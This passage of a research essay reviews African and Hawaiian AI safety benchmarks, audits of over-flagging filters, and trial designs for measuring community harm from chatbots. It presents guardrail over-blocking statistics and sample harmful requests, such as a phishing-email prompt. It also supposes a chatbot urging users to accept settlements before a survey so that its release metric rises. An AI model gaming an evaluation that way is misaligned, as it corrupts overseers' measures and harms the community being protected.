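UbuntuGuard evaluates one dialogue at a time, and its guardian model checks only whether the chatbot obeyed the rules. The benchmark relies on automated metrics, as do about 94% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro classified. Despite its name, its scoring does not depend on Ubuntu as a moral theory.

The rules about pastors come closest to that theory because they tell the chatbot to send the user to other people. But the test can record only whether the chatbot recommended a mentor, not whether the user ever met one. The AI agent that phones Themba's mother could obey every rule each evening for a year, and a tester who read all 365 dialogues might find no sign that Themba had stopped phoning her. A better rule might tell the agent to suggest that she call her son, but the test still wouldn't measure whether she did.

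Misinformation is the most common theme in the source questions, which also cover stereotypes, hate speech, specialised advice and matters of public interest. UbuntuGuard therefore measures mostly familiar harms, but in more places and by more local rules. The format could support a larger change in who judges the results. Some guardian models can apply any rules they are given, so a community could write its own rules instead of leaving that to GPT-5.

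### AfriGuard's native-speaker labels

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, gave African-language speakers much more of the work. Many of the researchers belong to Masakhane, a network that develops language technology for Africa. The team based its ten categories of harm on an existing benchmark, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and African writing on AI safety. They chose Grok 3 to write roughly 500 scenarios for each language, partly because other models' safeguards sometimes blocked sensitive subjects.

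In one scenario, fraudsters in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, pretend to raise money for refugees. Grok 3 wrote two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario. In this one, a harmless request asks how to register a charity in Goma, and a harmful request asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. A guardian model therefore cannot do well by blocking every mention of refugees.

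| | UbuntuGuard | AfriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the situations | African professionals | Grok 3, from the researchers' ten categories |
| Who decided what was unsafe | GPT-5, through its rules | Three native speakers for each language |
| What the model judges | Whether a dialogue breaks the rules | Whether a request is harmful, and in what way |
| Size of the test | 2,307 dialogues in ten languages | 9,940 requests in ten languages |

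UbuntuGuard's problems came from people, but its standard came from a model. AfriGuard used a model to generate the problems and had people apply the standard. A community might reasonably want its members both to raise the problems and to apply the standard. AfriGuard's speakers also rated whether each scenario was plausible and culturally authentic. They approved nearly all the scenarios in most languages, but only about 85% in Wolof.

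On average, all three speakers agreed on whether a request was safe nearly 99% of the time. This figure is inflated because Azime and colleagues asked teams with low agreement to recheck their labels. Many of the requests are also easy to judge, like the two about Goma. Speakers would probably agree less often on questions such as whether a chatbot should help someone hide a relationship from their family.

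Guardian models did worse than general-purpose ones here too. Nearly half scored an F1 of about 53 or less when separating harmful from harmless requests in African languages. A model with only 270 million parameters, which Azime and colleagues trained on their own data, was competitive with models up to 30 times its size. Closing gaps in coverage may therefore take fairly little compute once somebody has collected the data.

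AfriGuard's most useful finding is that when models failed to help with a harmful request in an African language, it was often because their replies were garbled or incomplete. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". The open model GPT-OSS 20B, for example, scored 6.4 out of 100 for language quality in African languages, compared with 53.7 in English. A tester who counted every unhelpful reply as a refusal would judge such a model safe, even though it would be just as unable to help with a harmless request, such as registering a charity. Researchers who extend a test to new languages therefore have to measure competence separately from refusal.

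An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced these quality scores. Azime and colleagues chose it partly because it would grade almost everything, whereas Claude Fable 5 failed to grade about 71% of the harmful requests in African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored highest, comes from the same developer as the judge, so the scores may be biased in its favour. The researchers had people check a sample of the verdicts.

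One of the ten categories, ethical and moral risk, came only from an African agenda for AI safety. It covers manipulation and deception that may be legal, and models often failed to recognise it. This category is closer to relational harm than most of the others, since the victim is usually someone outside the conversation. But each test item is a single request, so a correct label does not show how the deception would affect a family.

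### What teachers in Hawai'i wanted to check

In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked educators to help design tools they would use to audit AI, which means checking its output for problems. Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers already use chatbots to plan lessons. In March 2025, 22 educators from two elementary schools on O'ahu took part in four design workshops.

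The researchers chose most of the examples the teachers examined, after trying them out on other local educators. The examples included a maths problem about picking pineapples, a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook, and images of a classroom and a carved bamboo stamp. The teachers could also raise any other problem, and they decided what the tools should check for.

Some teachers worried about factual mistakes, and one had caught ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about Māui. Others objected to shallow symbols such as pineapples, which recall colonial plantations, and to history told from the US government's perspective. They also disliked classroom pictures that looked decades old or showed only Polynesian children, since many of their pupils are white. Most of these are familiar complaints about misinformation and stereotypes.

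Hawaiian proverbs and stories have several legitimate versions, so a fact-checker has no single correct text to compare them with. Teachers in one workshop proposed asking who wrote a source and who had taught that person. As one put it, "who was their kumu (teacher)?" Under this standard, two identical sentences could receive different verdicts if only one came through a line of teachers whom the community trusts. The Māori data principle of whakapapa similarly requires a record of the people and places that knowledge came from.

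This changes what a test measures, since the verdict depends on a relationship between people as well as on the words. The test still covers only one output at a time, so it could show that a story came from a respected elder's student but not whether children had stopped learning stories from elders.

Nobody has built the full tool, and it would be hard to build because language models cannot reliably trace where their answers come from and many of the relevant sources are not online. A database of teachers and stories could also attract the misuse that some of the educators feared, so Zhao and colleagues propose keeping it on local machines.

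The teachers disagreed about what was harmful. Most found the pineapple problem offensive, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it. Some had never heard of the bamboo stamp, so they were unlikely to notice a bad picture of one. Zhao and colleagues would give more weight to people with closer cultural knowledge. That is sensible for a stamp but riskier for disputed history, where it could strengthen the authority of people whom other community members want to challenge. Teachers in different workshops also disagreed about who should run the tool. One group favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. The participants were volunteers, and no pupils or administrators took part.

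The teachers mostly wanted to decide whether a lesson was fit for their class, and were less interested in improving the model. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes source users, whose content and judgments go into a benchmark, from target users, whose needs its scores should inform. Nayeem and Rafiei examined the documentation of 16 general AI resources, none designed mainly to test safety. The documentation for all 16 included information about their sources that outsiders could inspect. It also mentioned an intended use or audience in every case, but never in a form that anyone could check.

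In Hawai'i, the contributors and the target users are nearly the same people. They differ more in UbuntuGuard, because professionals wrote the questions in English, while the scores are meant to inform people who use chatbots in Ewe or Luganda. A rural clinic in Ghana could not tell from a good Ewe score whether the model correctly interprets its patients' descriptions of pain. Naming the target users would make such gaps easier to see but would not add a new kind of harm to the test.

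### When safety tools remove too much

Better detection can also hurt the groups it is supposed to protect. Developers use filters to remove undesirable text before they train a model, and guardian models, also called guardrails, to block harmful messages later. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters and three guardrails to find out whose mentions these tools flag most often.

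The study took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, and picked out sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. The filters included two word lists and two trained classifiers. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge. The largest differences appeared in the guardrails and in a list of sexual words called the Shutterstock list.

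| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these shares only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are not the shares of ordinary web text that the tools would flag. This method alone can create differences between groups. Suppose a word list flags 50 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. If the other filters flag 50 more sentences about the first group and none about the second, the list will account for 50% of the first group's flagged sentences and 100% of the second's, even though it flagged sentences about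 both groups at the same rate.

The audit also compares sentences on different subjects. Nearly all the flagged sentences about Central Americans contained a word from the sexual list, so many may have come from pornographic pages. A cleaner test would change only the group's name in each sentence. The gaps for women and transgender people are worth following up because they are consistent across all three guardrails, but they don't show that naming the group caused the flags.

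Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, including a remark about how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. These percentages probably exaggerate the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed. Two students also cannot represent the groups concerned, but the tools clearly flagged some of the sentences by mistake.

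Stranisci and colleagues audited safety tools with an ordinary fairness test, comparing how often the tools flag sentences that mention different groups. A collective harm would occur if filters removed most of what a community had written about itself. Future models would then describe that community mainly in outsiders' words, and no single member could correct this. The audit cannot detect such a loss because it counts sentences that mention a group regardless of who wrote them.

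The same risk applies to African languages. Azime and colleagues found that many guardrails wrongly flagged harmless requests in these languages, and making a guardrail stricter to catch more harm could add to these errors. Its F1 score on UbuntuGuard might still rise. On a balanced set, a model that catches 40% of violations with no false alarms scores 57, while one that blocks every conversation scores 67. AfriGuard averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless requests, so a model that blocked everything would score about 33. Developers who use either benchmark should also report false alarms separately for each language, because speakers of Ewe or Wolof can't use a chatbot that blocks their ordinary questions.

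## How to test for harm to a community

A developer testing for a town's loss of mediation could change the unit of analysis from a single reply to a whole town. The developer could also measure a different outcome, such as the number of quarrels that neighbours settle instead of users' satisfaction, or let someone else set the pass mark, the result a system must reach before release. Writers on relational ethics often ask for all three changes together, but a developer can make each one without the others. For example, a company could study forty towns and record only how much residents like the chatbot. It could also let a town council set the pass mark for an ordinary test of single replies.

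### Why a trial of individuals gives the wrong answer

Randomised trials are usually the best way to find out what a product does to people, because chance decides who gets it, but they can miss a harm that users and non-users share. Suppose a developer gives the chatbot that replaces mediation to 50 of the invented town's 100 residents, picked at random, and compares them with the other 50. Each user gains 2 units of well-being, but all 100 residents lose 2.5, so users end at −0.5 and non-users at −2.5. The trial would show a benefit of 2, although everyone is worse off than before the chatbot arrived.

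The trial goes wrong because the chatbot has already harmed the comparison group. Statisticians call it interference when one person's outcome depends on what other people receive. Recruiting more residents wouldn't help, since the gap between users and non-users would stay the same.

Vaccine researchers have studied this problem for over a century, because one person's risk of infection depends on how many others are infected. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) describes how they separate a vaccine's effects by comparing a population where some people are vaccinated with one where nobody is. The same comparisons work for the town, using a similar town without a chatbot as the second population.

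| Effect | Who is compared | Result with 50 users |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users and non-users in the same town | +2 |
| Indirect | Non-users and people in the town without a chatbot | −2.5 |
| Total | Users and people in the town without a chatbot | −0.5 |
| Overall | All residents and people in the town without a chatbot | −1.5 |

A trial of individuals overstates the chatbot's benefit because the chatbot harms people who don't use it. Vaccine trials can err in the other direction and understate the benefit, since a vaccine often protects some unvaccinated people too.

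In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) applies this reasoning to teenagers. In most published trials, a few people quit social media for a few weeks while their friends keep using it. Felton compares this to one smoker quitting in a cramped building full of smokers. Quitters may still see posts on friends' phones, be affected by their friends' low moods, or find that nobody meets in person any more. A small effect in such a trial is therefore weak evidence about whether mass adoption harmed teenagers, a question Felton leaves open.

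Felton defines a local effect, which occurs when one person's situation changes, and a global effect, which occurs when everyone's does. For the chatbot, with each average taken over all residents *i*:

Local effect = average of [*Y*ᵢ(only *i* has it) − *Y*ᵢ(nobody has it)]

Global effect = average of [*Y*ᵢ(everyone has it) − *Y*ᵢ(nobody has it)]

*Y*ᵢ is the well-being of resident *i*. In the town, the local effect is +1.95 and the global effect is −3. The local effect is the right one for a resident deciding whether to use the chatbot, while the global effect is closer to what a company or regulator needs when deciding whether to release it to everyone.

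Felton also points out that quitting may not undo the effects of joining. If the town's volunteers gave up mediation years ago, asking residents to stop using the chatbot for three weeks would not bring the volunteers back. Researchers might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the chatbot had done no damage.

### Randomising whole communities

The remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decides which communities get the product. A developer might recruit 40 villages, offer the chatbot in 20 of them, and survey people in all 40, including those who never use it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to choose a unit of randomisation that fits the pattern of interference. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) adds the practical reason that when an algorithm serves a whole school or hospital,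 researchers may be unable to limit it to certain people inside. Felton says such trials would suit research on widespread access to generative AI.

A more elaborate design randomises twice. In a Honduran trial described in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, researchers randomly assigned each village a share of households to receive the programme, then picked those households at random. Researchers testing a chatbot could offer it to none, a quarter, half or all of the residents, depending on the village. This would show whether the damage grows steadily or appears suddenly once too few people take part in mediation. The design is demanding, and *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that researchers rarely conduct it or can justify it.

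These designs usually assume that interference stays inside each group, as *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* explains. That assumption is plausible for a village's mediators, but less so for a language spoken across a region or a family like Themba's, whose members live in different places. If the chatbot's effects spread to the comparison villages, those villages get worse too, and the trial underestimates the harm.

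People also ignore their assignment. Felton cites a cluster trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani as suggestive evidence that quitting social media has a larger effect on each person when groups quit together. But only about 33% of the group members who were not the trial's main participants deactivated their accounts as asked. *Survey Reveals Impact of Social Media on Mental Health* (Yaputra, 2026) seems to describe the same experiment, with 1,502 social media users from 30 Indonesian provincial capitals. A chatbot trial would also face the opposite problem, because people in the comparison villages could open a rival chatbot on their phones.

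SMRC's *media sosial berdampak buruk terhadap kesehatan mental* (2026) describes Indonesian research into whether social media harms its users' mental health, and reports that quitting restored it. Mental health is an outcome for individuals, so a trial that measures only mental health can't show whether neighbours trust or help one another, even if it randomises groups.

### The cost of studying villages

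People in the same village tend to give similar answers, so a second interview there adds less information than an interview somewhere new. The design effect measures this loss:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of people surveyed in each village, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their answers. If ρ is 0, neighbours' answers are no more alike than strangers' answers, and if it is 1, everyone in a village gives the same answer. With 40 villages, 50 people surveyed in each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 2,000 answers then carry as much information as about 580 independent ones.

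*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that interviewing more people in the same villages soon stops helping.

| Villages | People surveyed in each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 580 |
| 40 | 200 | 8,000 | 730 |
| 40 | No limit | No limit | 800 at most |
| 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 910 |

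With 40 villages and 50 people in each, researchers would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the three-week flattery trial (about a fifth of a standard deviation) at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Interviewing more people in the same 40 villages would raise that chance to at most about four in five. The AI trial guidelines recommend a much stricter threshold for new claims (a p-value below 0.005), which would cut the chance with 50 people per village to about one in three.

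Hemming and colleagues describe a trial of support workers who encouraged breastfeeding. The researchers had only 40 midwifery teams, 20 in each group, and hoped to detect a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of mothers who breastfed. If the correlation within teams was 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough, but if it was 0.07, the trial could not detect that rise reliably however many women each team included.

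Researchers rarely know the correlation in advance. Most correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, and at 0.20 the 2,000 answers would provide only about as much information as 185 independent ones. Facts about the village as a whole provide even fewer observations. Each village has only one answer to whether its mediation panel still meets, so 40 villages provide 40 observations, no matter how many residents the researchers interview. Measuring collective harm therefore requires studying many communities, which may be one reason so few people have tried.

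### What to measure

Existing measures are of little help. In October 2025, Rismani and colleagues reported that none of their 791 measures included a case where anyone had traced a measurement of part of an AI system to harm that users later experienced. None of the papers discussed using the proposed measure for long-term monitoring. Their database searches ended in August 2023, so more recent work may do better.

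Rismani and colleagues classified 231 of the measures under interpersonal harm, which they define as damage to relations between people or communities. However, these measures cover privacy, the system's influence on its user, the user's sense of control, and well-being. A tester could apply nearly all of them without knowing anything about the user's relationships with other people. The researchers found no measures of cultural, socio-economic or political harm to society.

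"Commonality", a measure they placed in another category, comes closer to testing for harm to a community. It estimates whether the users of a recommendation system encounter the same cultural works and so share some experience of them. It can't be calculated for a single user. But it still measures what people encounter, not whether they talk about it with one another.

A village trial could measure what people do together more directly. Each of the outcomes below has a fairly obvious way to mislead.

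| Outcome | What researchers could record | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | How many neighbours a person would leave a house key with | People may trust someone who is cheating them |
| Mutual aid | Who lent, repaired or looked after something for whom last week | Help may fall because fewer people need it |
| Language use | Which language small children speak when they play | Children may switch when a stranger is listening |
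| Disputes settled locally | The share of quarrels that end in an agreement both sides accept | Families may press a victim to accept |

Researchers already use surveys to measure some of this. *What's up without WhatsApp?* describes a registered trial on social capital, roughly the trust and cooperation in a community, with about 1,200 household heads on three remote Indonesian islands or island groups. The researchers average answers on five-point scales into an index. The average would stay the same if trust rose and mutual aid fell by the same amount, so they should also report each part. The trial also records how much time people spend volunteering and socialising, which is closer to their behaviour than the ratings are.

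The AI trial guidelines warn against measures that are easy to score but don't capture what researchers want to know. But the harms they list for researchers to consider when planning, such as loss of skills, over-reliance and disrupted work, mostly affect individuals or workplaces, so a team could follow all 33 guidelines without checking whether neighbours had stopped helping each other.

Scoring these outcomes may also distort them. The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. If a release depended on the share of disputes settled locally, a company could have its chatbot spend the weeks before the survey urging users to accept any settlement, which would raise the share but make the settlements worse.

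A trial reduces this danger because the figure only has to show a difference between two groups of villages, and no village has to reach a target. Independent researchers could also agree on a long list of outcomes with the villages, seal it, and choose a few at random when the trial ends. The company would then have to protect every outcome on the list.

Measuring some practices changes them. Neighbours who know that researchers are recording favours may start to keep accounts themselves, and a favour that people expect to be repaid is no longer much of a gift. To limit this, researchers can ask rarely, and ask about the past week in general instead of having people keep a daily log. If that still does damage, they should leave the practice unmeasured and accept that they will know less about it.

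### Who sets the pass mark

Suppose a trial finds that the chatbot improves users' well-being but cuts the share of disputes settled locally by 15%. With the same result, the chatbot would pass if the developer had set the limit on that drop at 25%, but fail if the villages had set it at 10%.

Only about 27% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues collected came with a stated criterion. In hiring, many people use the rule that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Trust and mediation have no such convention, so somebody has to choose a criterion. The residents have the best claim to do so, because they bear the loss. They should decide by private vote before anyone knows the test results, including both residents who want the chatbot and those who don't.

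The rule also has to say whether an inconclusive trial counts against the developer or the residents. Suppose residents would accept a fall in trust of up to 0.1 standard deviations. A trial with 40 villages and 50 people in each might find no difference, but its margin of error would be about 0.16 standard deviations, so trust could have fallen by more than the residents allowed. If the developer only had to avoid a statistically significant harm, the easiest way to pass would be to run a small trial. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the chatbot passes only if the evidence rules out a loss larger than the agreed limit.

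### Permission as a condition of release

Authority over data, one of the CARE principles, needs a different kind of test. Suppose a benchmark for speech models gives up to 80 points for accuracy and 20 for having a people's permission to use its recordings. A model that transcribes perfectly but was trained without permission scores 80. A model trained with permission that gets 55 points for accuracy scores 75, so it ranks lower. This scoring lets a developer outweigh a people's right to refuse with better engineering.

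Counting permissions has the same fault. A developer that asked 95 peoples and ignored five would score 95%, but the five would have had no say. Permission works better as a condition that a developer either meets or does not. Similarly, a hospital that operates without a patient's consent cannot make up for it with good results.

The record of who agreed should also state the purposes they agreed to and how members could object. An evaluator would check the record before training, and could check before release that the product does only what the people allowed.

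This condition is practical when a developer uses a known archive or sells a feature for a named language, but much less practical for text from the whole web. A regulator could begin with identifiable collections, though this would leave out most of the text used to train large models.

Permission also doesn't replace a trial of effects, because a village could freely approve a chatbot that then ruins its mediation. The trial itself needs permission because it affects people who never agreed to take part. A resident who refuses the survey still lives among neighbours who may have stopped coming to mediation. The Ottawa Statement, a 2012 set of ethical guidelines for cluster trials, lets a community's representatives permit a trial but not consent on behalf of individual members. For a chatbot, researchers should probably ask both the council and the residents, and agree in advance on what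 would make them stop the trial.

### Relational impact assessments

Running a village trial for every product would be too expensive, so developers need a cheaper way to decide which products need one. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) propose relational impact assessments, modelled on environmental ones. They argue that common training methods, in which people compare one reply with another, miss attachments that build up over months.

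Before releasing a conversational system, the developer would report whether it remembers past conversations, keeps a consistent personality or mirrors the user's emotions, and whether it has a name, a face or a gendered voice. The developer would also report whether the likely users are children, isolated or unwell. The system would then be placed in one of four tiers, from a simple tool to a deep bond, and the developer's duties would grow with the tier.

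Pasandi and Pasandi tried this on Replika as it was before February 2023, when its owner removed romantic features without warning. They put Replika in the top tier, which would have required the company to tell users that the design encourages attachment and to prepare them for any change in the chatbot's personality. As evidence of the harm they wanted to prevent, they cite a Harvard Business School working paper, which found that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the change.

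However, they wrote this assessment three years later, when they already knew what had happened. A fairer test would be to have assessors rate new products and then check whether the high-tier ones did more damage. Pasandi and Pasandi acknowledge that nobody has yet validated a questionnaire for assigning the tiers, and that they have not tested the scheme across cultures.

The larger problem for communities is that the assessment covers only the bond between a user and a machine. The town's chatbot might give good advice without having a name, face or memory. The scheme would then place it in one of the two lowest tiers, which don't require an impact assessment, even though people could still stop going to the mediation meetings because of it. An assessment for communities would need other questions, such as what people now do for each other that the product would do instead, and who apart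 from its users would notice if they stopped. Answering these takes a few weeks of interviews, so a developer could ask them about many products and run trials only on the worrying ones.

### Whether wider tests weaken work on catastrophe

Many people who work on catastrophic risk would object to these tests. Developers have limited time to test a model before release and few people who can do it well. If those people also had to test for effects on village mediation, they would have less time to test for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where one mistake could kill a great many people. A long list of tests might also let a company advertise that it had passed most of them even if it had failed the most important one.

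Giving each test its own threshold answers the second worry, because a good result on trust then never makes up for a bad one on weapons. The same reasoning counts against turning permission into points.

The worry that community research will take time and people away from testing for catastrophic risks is harder to answer. The two kinds of work mostly need different staff, since someone who surveys villages is rarely qualified to test a model's knowledge of viruses. But they may draw on the same budget, and they certainly compete for the attention of the same executives and legislators. A separate fund for community research would prevent competition for money, but not for attention.

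Some people hold that even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction outweighs any local harm. If they are right, money should go to whatever reduces that risk most. But the same argument would count against spending to prevent fraud and discrimination and to keep children safe, which few of them want developers to give up. The argument shows that catastrophic risks should come first when they compete with local harms for resources, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

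People who have stopped making decisions together locally might also be worse at resisting a loss of control over AI. This is a guess that no trial has tested. It would be a mistake to justify village research mainly as protection against catastrophe.

The objection is strongest against tests that delay a release. A village trial could take a year, and developers now replace their models every few months. But the damage to mediation probably depends more on everyone having a private adviser than on which version of the model gives the advice. Researchers could therefore run one trial for each type of product and repeat it only when the product changes significantly, such as by starting to phone people's relatives for them. Tests of whether a model can help with weapons have to follow each new model much more closely, because a new capability may be dangerous immediately.

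### Before release and afterwards

How early a test can happen depends mainly on how many people have to use the product before the harm appears.

| What to check | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use a people's recordings | Before training | Developers cannot easily undo training |
| Whether the chatbot tells both sides of a quarrel that they are right | Before release | Testers can write both sides themselves |
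| How use affects a friend or relative | Before release, over several weeks | A small trial can survey both people |
| Trust, mutual aid and local mediation | During a gradual release | Many people in one place must use it |
| Whether children still speak a language | For years after release | The change may take a generation |

A gradual release offers the best chance to study whole communities. If a company already plans to reach 40 regions over a year, it can randomize the order and compare regions that have the product with those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, and *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that statisticians have worked out design effects for it. The trial would miss harms that take more than a year to appear, because no comparison regions remain once the last one has the product.

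After that, researchers must rely on observation. Vaccine researchers do the same, Halloran explains, because withholding an approved vaccine from a comparison group is often unethical. In Israel, one team matched 596,618 people newly vaccinated against COVID-19 with similar unvaccinated people. A developer with usage records could match even more chatbot users with non-users, but would repeat the mistake of the trial in the town, because the chatbot would affect the non-users too.

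Comparisons between places are more promising. Felton suggests studying what happens when schools ban smartphones or countries set age limits for social media, and researchers could do the same wherever a government restricts a chatbot. These methods work best for short-term effects, because more things change over longer periods. For example, a town that loses its mediators over ten years may also have lost its factory. Felton recommends combining such comparisons with trials, surveys and long-term fieldwork, so that the weaknesses of one method do not affect every result.

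All of these methods require data on what a community was like before the AI system was released. Researchers can't go back later and count how many quarrels neighbours used to settle, or record which language children spoke in the playground. A baseline survey is therefore the most urgent of these measures. It costs far less than a trial and need not delay a release by more than a few weeks.

Monitoring also achieves little unless somebody has to act on it. Before release, the developer and the communities could agree that the company must change the product or withdraw it locally if mediation falls by a set amount. For a language, the agreement should depend on which language parents speak to their babies, because by the time the number of fluent adults begins to fall, there may already be a generation of children who never learned it.
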